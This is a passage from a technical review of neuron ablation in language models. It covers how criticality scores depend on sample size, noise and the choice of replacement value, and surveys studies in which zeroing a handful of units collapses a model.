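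inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the test on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense, meaning that every token passes through the whole MLP, and six were mixtures of experts. The study fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token. In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, Google's family of open models, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons rose in every family.

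| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Even in the largest Gemma model, the average neuron is among those needed on about one token in five. The figure for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B also depends on whether it includes the one shared expert that Tigges and colleagues left untouched, which processes every token. With that expert included, inneratom-ai calculates that their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons, and that ranking all of them together reduces the share needed to 12%.

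In a mixture-of-experts model, a neuron can have an effect only on tokens that reach its expert. If one token in 32 does, a sample of 10,000 tokens tests the neuron on only about 310. Its criticality score may be lower than that of a neuron in a dense model just because it was tested on fewer tokens. Routing can also make neurons look more specialised than they are. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the model's own router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai hasn't yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used.

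### Sample size, odd tokens and noise

Adding inputs can raise a maximum but never lower it. Suppose a neuron's effect across inputs follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1. The expected maximum is about 5.2 over 100 inputs and 9.8 over 10,000, while the sample average stays close to 1. Two studies with different sample sizes can therefore report very different scores for the same neuron, and a cut-off such as "critical above 6" can't be interpreted without the number of inputs.

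The growth is sometimes predictable. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the highest probability of a harmful answer among far more prompts than they could test. After the probabilities are transformed, the threshold for the top 1/n of prompts rises roughly linearly with log n. They fitted a line to the ten highest values in their sample and extended it. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk for 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

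A researcher could extrapolate the effects of ablating a neuron in the same way, but a factor of ten is a wide margin of error for a ranking. Jones and colleagues also warn that the forecasts depend on which prompts are sampled, and that the sample may be too small to capture the extremes. The method works worst for Neuron B, because if the sample lacks its trigger, the ten highest values are all zero and there is no trend to extend.

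A maximum also depends on a single measurement, so one strange token can determine the score, such as a corrupted character or a fragment of computer code in a collection of news articles. The effect on that token may be real, but the score doesn't distinguish an effect on one token from an effect on one input in four. All the versions of B in the first table have the same maximum.

Numerical noise is a more serious problem because it affects every neuron. Computers round numbers at each step, and even a negligible change to one activation can alter the rounding throughout the later layers. If these errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the largest across 10,000 inputs will be about 4σ. A neuron with no meaningful effect could therefore score about 4σ, and the highest score among hundreds of thousands of such neurons would be higher still.

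### Can anyone measure the effect of one neuron?

Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, tested whether importance scores are reliable enough to decide which parts of a reasoning model to delete. Mishra used four models from the Qwen2.5 family or derived from it, two with 1.5 billion parameters and two with 7 billion. One model of each size had learned to reason by training on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. Each round of scoring used 128 school maths problems that the model had solved, along with its written reasoning. A component's importance was how much removing it raised the loss on a chosen set of tokens.

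The choice of tokens mattered a great deal. The loss on the final answer is almost zero (between 0.00009 and 0.0036) because the model has usually stated the answer in its reasoning already. When Mishra used the scores to decide which attention heads to delete, scoring by the final answer led to accuracy 27.6 and 32.2 percentage points lower in the two smaller models than scoring by the reasoning tokens. Results for the larger models varied too much between repetitions to show which choice was better.

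For neurons, Mishra measured the loss on reasoning tokens in the 1.5-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1. The model has 250,880 neurons. To estimate the noise, Mishra applied a sham perturbation no larger than a rounding error, which changed the loss by about 0.0001. The median effect of a single neuron was 0.000024, about a quarter of that.

Mishra then split the problems into two halves, scored the neurons on each half and compared the rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means the rankings agree perfectly, and 0 means no correlation between them.

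| Neurons removed together | Rank correlation between halves |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.059 |
| 3 | −0.366 |
| 30 | 0.367 |
| 100 | 0.781 |

The correlation stayed above 0.8 for groups of more than 100 neurons. Groups of about 100 were also the smallest whose effects exceeded the noise. Mishra concludes that researchers shouldn't score single neurons, and should instead score groups of at least 100 neurons, or larger components such as attention heads.

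The effects of removing neurons one at a time also did not sum to the effect of removing them together. In all 50 groups of 100 neurons, the sum of the separate effects was negative, which predicts that removing the group would lower the loss. Removing the whole group raised the loss in 45 of the 50. Mishra attributes this to cancellation between neurons. But if the separate effects were mostly noise, about half of the sums should have been positive. A small constant bias in the estimates, added up over 100 neurons, could also make every sum negative.

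The estimates may be unreliable. Mishra describes the neuron experiments as ablations but states in the limitations section that the neuron scores came from attribution patching, a gradient-based approximation. These scores had a rank correlation of only 0.65 with real ablation and failed Mishra's validation test, so Mishra reports neuron results only for groups.

The rankings were still informative. Removing the 1% of neurons with the highest importance raised the loss by 0.70, while removing random groups, including larger ones, raised it by between 0.007 and 0.085. Mishra also ranked neurons by how much more they contributed to reasoning than to comparable text without reasoning. Removing the top 1% by this measure raised the loss by 0.42, so the neurons that looked specific to reasoning mattered less to reasoning than the generally important ones. A median below the noise floor shows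 that the typical neuron has no measurable effect on average, but a few neurons could still have large effects, and a criticality score is meant to find those.

Mishra's scores also average over the data, so their noise floor doesn't apply directly to a maximum. Suppose the average covers 10,000 tokens and the rounding errors on different tokens are independent. A floor of 0.0001 for the average then corresponds to an error of about 0.01 on each token, and the largest of 10,000 such errors is about 0.04. A neuron that raises the loss by 1 on only one token has an average effect of 0.0001, which can't be distinguished from noise, but its maximum is 25 times the floor for maxima. By contrast, a neuron that raises the loss by 0.001 on every token has an average effect ten times the floor for averages, but its maximum is too small to distinguish from noise. A maximum therefore needs its own noise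 test, with a much higher floor than the one for averages, but Mishra's result doesn't refute criticality scores.

### Checking a high score

The noise test should copy the whole scoring procedure. The researcher applies a sham perturbation to each neuron on the same inputs, takes the maximum effect over those inputs, and compares it with the criticality score. Comparing a maximum with an average sham effect would make nearly every neuron look critical. Repeating the highest-scoring cases with more precise arithmetic also helps, because Mishra ran the models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Running everything in 32 bits would take a lot of compute, but checking one input for each neuron near the top of the list takes little.

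A high quantile is less sensitive than the maximum to a single odd token. With 10,000 inputs, the 99.9th percentile is roughly the tenth-largest effect, so one corrupted character can't determine it. It also converges as the sample grows. However, it can miss rare effects. In the first table, the 99.9th percentile is zero for any version of B that fires less than once in a thousand inputs. A researcher looking for rare triggers still needs the maximum, and can report the quantile beside it.

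Held-out inputs guard against a selection effect. Neurons at the top of a list tend to rank there partly because they are important and partly by chance, so their scores are likely to fall on new data. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses a similar split for harmful answers, with 30% of a set of 7,725 prompts used to predict the worst cases in the other 70%. If F(τ) is the share of inputs with a value of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new inputs exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)^n. For neurons, the split should be between documents, so that near-copies of the same text don't end up on both sides.

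A neuron's score can fall to zero on held-out data even when its effect is real. If researchers split the four inputs of the original example into two halves, B scores 0 on one and 5 on the other, even without noise. A better test for such neurons is to write new inputs that resemble the trigger, keeping the suspicious token but changing the words around it, and see whether the effect returns.

The most informative option is to publish the maximum along with the average, median, and a few high quantiles of the distribution of effects, the share of inputs above the noise floor, and the input that produced the top score. This requires no extra runs, since the researcher has already measured every effect. The lower part of the distribution can reveal a role that the top input doesn't. One neuron that Oikarinen and Weng examined in ResNet-50 responds to snow and skiing at its highest activations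 and to dogs at lower ones.

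## Why zero, and what other replacement values would show

Removing a neuron always means replacing its value with another, and each replacement gives a different comparison with the intact network. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* calls zero an arbitrary choice because there is no reason to expect it to be neutral for a component.

Replacing a neuron's activation a_i(x) with a value r changes the representation just after its layer by |a_i(x) − r| × ‖w_i‖. With r = 0, this is the same-layer formula from earlier. Suppose a neuron's activation varies between 9 and 11, with an average of 10. Setting it to zero shifts the activation by at least 9 on every input, while setting it to 10 shifts it by at most 1. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, explains the difference by splitting a component's output into its average and its deviation from that average.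 Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the deviation.

### Two sources of damage

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that replacing a component's value can harm a model. Deletion removes the information that the component carried about the input. Spoofing inserts false information. The model may then process the input as if it were a different one, or the false information may conflict with what other components carry and produce activations unlike any from training.

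They illustrate this with a classifier that has two possible inputs and relies on a single component to tell them apart. The intact classifier gives the right label a probability of 1. Without the component's information, a sensible classifier would give each label a probability of 0.5, for a KL divergence of about 0.69. If the component instead takes the value that belongs to the other input, the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of 1 and the divergence is infinite. The component carried the same information in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the replacement.

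Setting a neuron to zero can also spoof, meaning that it can give the rest of the network misleading information. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) places each replacement on a scale where +1 is the component's normal value on an input, −1 is its value on a contrasting input, and 0 is the neutral midpoint. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on a matching false one, so the midpoint is 2. Setting the activation to zero removes the difference between the two statements, but for the true statement it is −2 on the scale, beyond the false statement's value of −1. Zero is neutral only if the midpoint is zero, and the paper reports that this is rarely the case for units specialised for a task.

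Values outside the normal range don't always matter. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that common interventions push representations away from the ones a model normally produces. This is harmless if later computation ignores the directions that changed, but it can also activate pathways that are normally dormant. The paper offers no general way to tell the two cases apart. This is hard partly because, as *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out, nobody knows in advance which interventions on a real network work for the right reason.

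A maximum makes the problem worse, because the top input may be the one where the replacement did the most artificial damage.

### When zero means "off"

Zero is a natural replacement value for a ReLU neuron that is usually inactive. If the neuron fires on 5% of inputs, it outputs zero on the other 95%, so zeroing it on an input where it fires sets it to its most common value.

Even if a neuron often takes the replacement value, the combination of activations may be new. Li and Janson note that the other neurons in a layer usually determine a neuron's value almost completely. For example, if two neurons always fire together, setting one to zero while the other fires creates a combination that never occurs naturally, even if each neuron is often silent. Nearly every replacement is therefore out of distribution, so Li and Janson prefer to ask whether it inserts misleading information.

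A neuron that is always on has no "off" state at zero. Its average output acts as a bias, a constant added to every representation, and the network learned its later weights with that constant present. Gated neurons can also behave this way. If a SwiGLU neuron usually has a gate value of 1 before the SiLU and a second value of 2, its activation is usually near 1.46. Even for a neuron that takes both signs, zero may be an unusual value.

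Training with dropout can make zero a neutral replacement value. Dropout sets random activations to zero during training, so the network learns to work without them. Li and Janson argue that zero ablation then accurately measures the effect of deleting a component, but that dropout also encourages many components to share the same work. This makes the network harder to divide into parts with distinct roles.

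### The main alternatives

| Method | Replacement r for activation a(x) | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Nothing |
| Mean | Average of a(x′) over a dataset | Reference inputs |
| Resampled | a(x′) for a randomly drawn input x′ | Reference inputs and random draws |
| Counterfactual | a(π(x)), where π(x) is a matched version of x | A suitable partner for every input |
| Peak | y_k + ε/2, the centre of the fullest histogram bin | Reference inputs and a bin width ε |
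| Optimal | The constant c that minimises the average of L(M(x; a ← c), M(x)) | Reference inputs and optimisation |

In the last row, M(x) is the intact model's output, M(x; a ← c) is the output with the activation fixed at c, and L is a measure of the difference between the two outputs, such as KL divergence.

Counterfactual ablation is the only one of these whose replacement depends on the current input. The partner π(x) usually shares most of its words with x and differs in the detail under study, such as a name. This limits conflicts with the rest of the network, but the replacement can still carry useful information about x. Someone also has to design the pairs, which is difficult for general text.

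Resampling uses only values that the neuron actually takes, but it can insert a strong signal from an unrelated input. It also adds randomness, and taking the maximum over inputs will tend to select the most damaging draws. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) draws one replacement per attention head and keeps it fixed for all comparisons, so differences between conditions don't come from different draws. Fixing the draw would also help with neurons, although a score would then depend on which value was drawn.

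### The three-neuron example with other replacements

In the original example, neuron A's activation is always 1, C's is always 2, and B's is 0 on the first three inputs and 5 on the last. Mean ablation replaces A's activation with 1 and C's with 2, so nothing changes and both neurons score 0. It replaces B's activation with 1.25, which changes the representation by 1.25 on each of the first three inputs and by 3.75 on the last.

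| Replacement | A's score | C's score | B's replacement | B's maximum | B's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 5 | 1.25 |
| Mean | 0 | 0 | 1.25 | 3.75 | 1.875 |
| Resampled from the four inputs | 0 | 0 | 0 or 5 | Up to 5 | 1.875 (expected) |
| Peak | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.25 |
| Midpoint of the range | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

B has the highest maximum in every row, so that conclusion still holds. The ranking of A above C depended on the size of constant outputs, which only zero ablation removes, so it does not hold under the other methods.

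B's average rises under mean ablation even though its maximum falls. Half of the total change now comes from inputs on which B was inactive, because mean ablation partly activates it there. This is a small example of spoofing, and it shows that mean ablation isn't necessarily less disruptive than zero ablation.

The problem shrinks as the trigger gets rarer. If B fired on one input in 10,000, its mean would be 0.0005 and its maximum would be 4.9995 under mean ablation, against 5 under zero ablation. The choice between zero and the mean therefore hardly matters for rare-trigger neurons that are otherwise silent, and it matters most for neurons that are always on.

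### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson designed optimal ablation to minimize spoofing. Any replacement chosen independently of the input deletes all of the component's information about that input. So if one such replacement does more damage than another, the extra damage can't come from deletion. Li and Janson therefore look for the constant that does the least damage on average, starting from the mean and adjusting it by gradient descent.

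They tested this on the 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks of GPT-2 small. The model had to supply the final "John" in sentences where Mary gives something to John. The loss gap in the table is the KL divergence between the intact model's predictions and the ablated model's.

| Replacement | Average loss gap | Optimal gap as a share of this gap (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
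|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resampled | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, at least 89% of the damage from zero ablation came from using zero as the replacement value. Zero also produced the ranking least similar to that of counterfactual ablation, which Li and Janson consider the best of the earlier methods when suitable input pairs exist.

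These percentages don't transfer directly to single neurons. The output of a head or an MLP block is a long vector, and zeroing all of it removes a large constant contribution along with the information. A neuron contributes along only one direction, so zeroing it should cause less spoofing, although zeroing a strongly active neuron could still cause it.

Finding the best constant by gradient descent for hundreds of thousands of neurons would be expensive. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) derives an approximation for a single unit, using the slope g_s and curvature h_s of the loss on each sample s:

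c* = (Σ h_s a_s − Σ g_s) / Σ h_s

If the slopes sum to zero and the curvature is the same everywhere, c* is the ordinary mean. If the curvature on B's fourth input were three times that on the others, c* would be 15/6 = 2.5, because errors on that input would raise the loss more. The paper uses the remaining loss increase as an importance score, so a unit scores low if replacing it with some constant raises the loss only slightly.

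Both methods minimise average damage, but the matching choice for a criticality score would be the constant that minimises maximum damage. If damage is measured as the change at the neuron's own layer, that constant is the midpoint between the neuron's lowest and highest activations, which gives B a score of 2.5. But a single extreme input can move the midpoint far, and using the midpoint makes B's average change twice as large as under zero ablation.

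### Peak ablation

Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) start from a similar distinction in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*. They suggest that each neuron has a default activation when the input contains nothing relevant to it, and that replacement values further from this default add more noise. Peak ablation estimates the default by sorting a neuron's activations into narrow bins and taking the centre of the fullest one. If a neuron's activations cluster near −2 and 2, their mean could be 0, a value the neuron rarely takes, while the peak would be near −2 or 2.

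They tested attention neurons, which are the individual numbers in an attention head's output before its final weight matrix. They removed random sets of these neurons in steps of 10%, and the table gives the loss after they removed half. For the last column, they took activations from random characters, random tokens or generated text, or from random pixels for the image model ViT.

| Model | Intact | Peak | Mean | Zero | Random inputs |
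|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 1.89 | 2.35 | 2.43 | 2.49 | 4.52–5.88 |
| OPT 1.3B | 2.24 | 2.93 | 3.09 | 3.19 | 4.26–4.89 |
| RoBERTa Large | 3.75 | 5.00 | 5.19 | 5.33 | 7.85–10.09 |
| ViT Base | 0.77 | 2.52 | 2.47 | 2.46 | 3.22 |

In the three language models, replacing activations with the peak did less damage than replacing them with zero or the mean, but the differences were small, and in ViT they weren't statistically significant. At 90% removal in RoBERTa, activations from random tokens gave the lowest loss (11.32, against 13.53 for the peak). Pochinkov and colleagues attribute the similar results for the three constants to most of these neurons having activations centred on zero. They chose attention neurons partly because MLP activation functions are biased towards positive values, which makes MLP neurons harder to analyse. Their results therefore provide little evidence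 about MLP neurons, which criticality scores usually cover.

### How often the choice changes the result

Several later studies repeated their main experiments with other replacement values. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), ablating five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered performance on school maths problems by 40.6 with zero and 36.3 with the mean, while the drop on general tasks was 1.0 either way. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* found that its main comparison between sets of neurons held for zero, mean and counterfactual ablation.

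Agreement between zero and mean ablation is less informative when the mean activations are close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the drops in grammatical accuracy from the two methods in seven models. The correlation was between 0.988 and 0.999 in five of them, 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. In the five models with near-perfect agreement, the mean activations were about 0.0001 or smaller, so the two methods inserted almost the same number. GPT-2 is a more useful test because its means are often clearly different from zero, and there the choice of replacement value affected the results. The mean ablation used a single average over all units in all layers, so the comparison didn't test replacing each neuron's activation with its own mean.

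The effect of the replacement value also depends on the type of experiment. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) identified the parts of a transformer needed for particular predictions. Replacing those parts broke the prediction in 81% of cases with zero, 74% with the mean and 75% with resampling. Keeping only those parts and replacing everything else preserved the prediction in 33% of cases with zero, 5% with the mean and 3% with resampling. Criticality scores come from the first type of experiment, with only one neuron replaced, so they should depend less on the replacement value than tests that replace most of the network.

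### Reward models: zero was steadier than the mean

*Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (Tanwar and Atanasova, 2026) reports the strongest result in favour of zero. Developers use reward models in training to score a language model's answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. Tanwar and Atanasova trained 54 reward models from six small base models, some for helpfulness, some for harmlessness and some for both, with three runs of each combination. They then ablated the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation and measured how often each model still gave the better of two answers the higher score.

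The spread between runs was smaller with zero ablation in 17 of the 18 combinations. For the helpfulness models based on SmolLM2-135M, accuracy was 61.4% with a spread of 1.75 under zero ablation, and 34.2% with a spread of 42.69 under mean ablation. Tanwar and Atanasova therefore chose zero for the rest of their experiments.

A steadier result isn't necessarily more accurate, since a biased measurement can be consistently wrong. But some of the mean-ablation results are hard to explain as lost information. A model that had lost all relevant information should be right about half the time, yet accuracy fell to 6.7% in one combination and 22.1% in another. In the harmlessness models based on GPT-2 large, accuracy after mean ablation was 79.4%, higher than the intact models' 72.1% in validation. The inserted values were probably affecting the preferences directly.

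The selection method may have made this instability more likely. Neurons with the highest average activation tend to have means furthest from zero, so mean ablation held thousands of neurons at high values at once. In the SmolLM2 models, Tanwar and Atanasova also define a neuron's activation as its gate output, before the network multiplies it by the second value. Setting the gate to zero silences the neuron, but fixing it at its mean still lets the output vary with the input. GPT-2 has no gates and shows the same instability, so gating can't be the whole explanation. The result is a good argument against mean-ablating large groups of strongly active neurons, but it doesn't show which replacement is better for one neuron at a time.

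### Flattening a neuron instead of deleting it

Shreyas, Kembhavi and Moharir (2026), in *Empirical Margin Sensitivity*, leave the activation alone and change the output vector w. They replace the size of every entry with the average size and keep the signs:

ŵ = sign(w) × average(|w|)

In what Shreyas and colleagues call crushing, each number keeps its sign but takes the average size. For example, (4, −1, 1, −2) becomes (2, −2, 2, −2). The sizes still add up to 8, but they no longer differ. Crushing removes a neuron's fine-grained tuning but keeps the neuron, whereas zero ablation removes both. It also has no effect when the neuron's activation is zero, so it doesn't switch on a silent neuron.

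This replacement always changes the output vector less than zero ablation does. The ratio of the two changes is the standard deviation of the entries' absolute values divided by the root mean square of the entries. It is 0.52 in this example and would be about 0.60 for normally distributed weights. A neuron whose entries all have the same absolute value is left unchanged, so it scores zero even if the model can't work without it. A low score on this measure therefore doesn't show that deleting the neuron would be safe.

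Empirical Margin Sensitivity is the average drop in the margin after crushing a neuron. The margin is the logit difference between the correct answer and the strongest wrong one. Shreyas and colleagues measured this sensitivity in ten medical and general-purpose language models on questions from MedQA, a medical exam benchmark. They first used gradients to select candidate neurons, then crushed these one at a time and kept those whose effect was more than two standard deviations above that of random neurons. This left 38 to 66 neurons in each of the six medical models. The researchers estimate that as many as 18–27% of these could be false positives.

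They then mean-ablated each set. MedQA accuracy fell by 6 to 28 points, although they didn't test random sets of the same size for comparison. The largest drop, 28.4 points, was in AlphaMed-8B, where the same ablation left accuracy on two other medical benchmarks almost unchanged.

The two interventions sometimes had different effects. In two models, crushing these neurons increased the average margin on PubMedQA, a benchmark based on research abstracts, which suggests that their tuning was interfering. But mean-ablating them changed accuracy there by −0.4 and −3.3 points. To explain this, Shreyas and colleagues point to the difference between the interventions and to the mixture of helpful and harmful neurons in each set. They also measured margins only on questions the model already answered correctly, so a larger margin couldn't add any correct answers.

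### The case for and against zero

Replacing an activation with zero requires no reference data, so the score doesn't depend on which texts were used to compute an average. Zero is also the same for every neuron and every model, and anyone can reproduce it exactly. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026), which removes weights instead of activations, keeps zero as the "most transparent fixed replacement rule". Using the overall mean weight instead changed the median KL divergence by only about 2%, but the mean was so close to zero that a large difference was unlikely.

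Zero ablation also shows the practical effect of deleting a neuron to shrink a model or losing it to a hardware failure, since both replace its output with zero. In these cases, losing the neuron's constant contribution does real damage, so the score should include it. An engineer could often avoid this damage by adding the neuron's mean contribution to the next layer's bias, and mean ablation would then predict the result better.

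The main argument against zero is that the resulting score mixes a neuron's constant contribution with the information that varies between inputs. A neuron that outputs 10 on every input can score far above one that distinguishes between inputs but only ranges from 0 to 2. That ranking is misleading if the aim is to find out what a neuron contributes to particular decisions.

Running both zero and mean ablation on the highest-scoring neurons takes little compute. If a neuron scores high with zero and close to nothing with its own mean, the network depends on its constant output. If it scores high with both, the input that produced each maximum is worth checking, because the top input with zero is usually one on which the neuron was strongly active, while the top input with the mean may be one on which the neuron was silent and the ablation switched it on.

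## Neurons whose removal breaks the whole model

The most critical units are those whose removal destroys nearly everything a language model can do. Three recent studies found small sets of such units, but none computed a criticality score. They ranked units by some other measure, then zeroed more and more of the top ones together until the model broke down.

### Three units in a 72-billion-parameter model

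Qin and colleagues, in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, tested 21 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They ranked units using only one 30-token passage from Wikipedia. They made 100 copies of its input vectors, added strong random noise to each copy, and calculated how much each unit's activation changed on average. They then zeroed the top unit, the top two, the top three and so on, and stopped once perplexity on the passage was at least ten times its normal value. The table gives the perplexity on a larger collection of Wikipedia articles for some of the models.

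| Model | Units zeroed | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 9.98 | 6.25 × 10^21 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 3 | 10.23 | 22,400 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 10 | 9.75 | 96,400 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-Instruct | 13 | 8.46 | 2,670,000 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 45 | 7.40 | 101 |

The perplexity rise of "up to 20 orders of magnitude" occurred in Gemma-7B, not in the 72-billion-parameter model that the abstract mentions in the same sentence. In the larger model, perplexity rose by a factor of about 2,200. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so random guessing would give a perplexity of about 256,000. A perplexity of 10^21 means that the damaged model is confident in wrong tokens and gives the correct ones far less probability than random guessing would.

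Qwen2.5-32B is a partial exception. Its perplexity rose only about 14-fold, and the researchers found no set of units within the top 1,000 whose removal raised it a hundredfold.

In three models with 70 to 72 billion parameters, scores on all seven benchmarks fell to exactly zero. When asked for the capital of France, the damaged Llama-3.3-70B produced a row of backslashes. Some of the scoring was very lenient. The coding score counted any answer from which a program could extract code, whether or not the code worked, and one maths score counted answers that looked like mathematical reasoning. A zero on such tests is convincing evidence that the model can no longer write sensible text, but not that each ability disappeared separately. Random guessing would score about 25% on the four-choice science questions, so a zero there means the model gave no usable answers.

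The finding is stable in other respects. Qin and colleagues found the same three units in one model using each of 16 texts in five languages. Zeroing the units they found in Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct also broke its base model, so the dependence probably arises in pretraining. Results in 16-, 32- and 64-bit arithmetic were almost identical, which rules out the rounding noise that affects measurements of ordinary neurons.

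### What the study counts as a neuron

The 72-billion-parameter model has 80 layers with 29,568 MLP hidden units each, or about 2.4 million neurons in the usual sense, far fewer than the 1.1 billion it supposedly has. The conference slides for *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* describe the zeroed units as about 10^−8 of "total parameters", but three out of 72 billion is about 4 × 10^−11.

Most of the critical units are in down_proj, the matrix W_out from the background section. Its output is the list of numbers that the MLP layer adds to the residual stream. A "neuron" in down_proj is therefore probably one position in that list, and every neuron in the layer contributes to it. Suppose a neuron adds (6, 0, −3) to the stream. Zeroing that neuron removes all three numbers, whereas zeroing the first position removes the 6 and whatever the other neurons add there, but leaves the −3.

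The same study also tested neurons in the usual sense. In a SwiGLU layer, zeroing either the gate or the second value sets the neuron's output to zero. Zeroing ten random neurons this way in Llama-3.2-1B left perplexity at 17.92. When 1,000 random neurons were zeroed, perplexity averaged 113 over 100 draws, with a standard deviation of 191. This wide spread suggests that a few draws included a very influential neuron.

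Zeroing the ten top-ranked neurons raised perplexity from 17.9 to 73.6 in Llama-3.2-1B and from 13.5 to 16.5 in Llama-3.2-3B. These figures are less certain because the paper also lists them as the result of zeroing random neurons. If they are right, the top neurons matter a great deal in the smaller model, but the damage is far less than that from the down_proj units.

Qin and colleagues also zeroed every combination of the four critical down_proj units in these two models.

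| Units zeroed | Perplexity, Llama-3.2-1B | Perplexity, Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Any one | 18.1–18.5 | 13.4–13.7 |
| Any two | 19.0–19.7 | 13.9–14.2 |
| Any three | 22.7–24.9 | 15.4–30.2 |
| All four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

Removing a single unit never raised perplexity by more than about 3%. A ranking based on the average change in loss from removing one unit at a time could easily miss all four.

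### Four units in a model that describes images

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, ran a similar search on two vision-language models, which combine an image-processing network with a language model. They showed each model 300 images from each of ten categories, such as dogs, cups and trains, and asked for a description. They zeroed units in order of importance until perplexity jumped at least tenfold in one step and, at the same time, an automatic measure of how well the description matched the image fell to about the level of random pairings.

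In LLaVA-1.5-7b, zeroing four down_proj units was enough to break the model for every category. For dogs, perplexity rose from 2.2 to 14,400. Zeroing five gate units also broke the model. Three were in layer 1 and two in layer 30 of the language model's 32 layers (counting from zero). Gate units correspond to neurons in the usual sense, so this result is the most direct evidence in the three studies that removing a few neurons can break a model.

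InstructBLIP-vicuna-7b was much harder to break, which took removing between 1,000 and 14,400 down_proj units, depending on the category. Lu and colleagues conclude that InstructBLIP is more robust, but they ranked units by average activation size in LLaVA and by activation multiplied by gradient in InstructBLIP. The second method may have missed the few units that matter most. They acknowledge that their sets are sufficient to cause a collapse but may not be the smallest.

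As a control, they zeroed equal numbers of random units several times and report a negligible effect, but they give no figures. They also zeroed units in the parts of the models that process images. The descriptions then stopped matching the images, but perplexity rose no more than about fivefold. In LLaVA, this required zeroing 17–30% of the units in the image encoder. The units that can break the whole model therefore seem to be in the language part.

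### Keystone neurons

In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for units that are strongly active whatever the task. They gave each model four prompts (general knowledge, maths, coding and a maths problem in Chinese) and averaged the size of each unit's activation over the generated answer. They kept the units that ranked near the top of their layer and matrix for all four prompts. They then zeroed a growing share of these until the model's abilities collapsed, and called the resulting set "keystone neurons".

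Their unit is a row or column of a weight matrix, in attention as well as in the MLPs. They count 1,245,184 units in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 458,752 MLP neurons. Their total equals two units per MLP neuron, one for its incoming weights and one for its output vector, plus the attention units.

The base version of Llama-3.1-8B had 30 keystone neurons and the instruction-tuned version had 90. Other models had from 22 to 11,483, with the largest sets in mixture-of-experts models. Ji and colleagues repeated the search with five separate groups of prompts, and the resulting sets overlapped by 74% to 97% on average, depending on the model. They also tested several alternative explanations in the instruction-tuned Llama.

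| Intervention | General knowledge (MMLU) | Maths (MATH-500) | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 49.6% | 11.8 |
| Zero 90 random units | 70.6% | 48.6% | 11.8 |
| Zero the same number of units with large weights | 67.6% | 29.5% | 13.6 |
| Zero the 90 keystone neurons | 0% | 0% | 522 |
| Swap each keystone neuron for a random one from the same layer and matrix | 0% | 0% | 3,647 |
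| Zero about 10% of all units at random | 0% | 0% | 7,910 |

These controls are much more thorough than those in the vision-language study. They show that the damage doesn't come from the number of units, the size of their weights or the choice of zero as the replacement value.

However, a model can score zero on benchmarks and still predict text fairly well. Zeroing the 126 keystone neurons in Qwen3-8B also brought every benchmark score to zero, but perplexity on web text rose only from 15.7 to 19.5, so the model must have kept much of what it learned. It more likely fails when generating a complete answer, where each bad token becomes part of the input for the next.

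### Single weights and very large activations

Research on individual weights probably explains at least some of these collapses. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that removing a single parameter, which they call a super weight, can raise a model's perplexity by three orders of magnitude. A super weight is an entry in the down_proj matrix of an early layer, so it belongs to one neuron's output vector. In Llama-7B, removing the super weight destroyed the model's ability to generate text. Removing 7,000 other unusually large weights, some of them larger than the super weight, lowered accuracy by at most a few percentage points.

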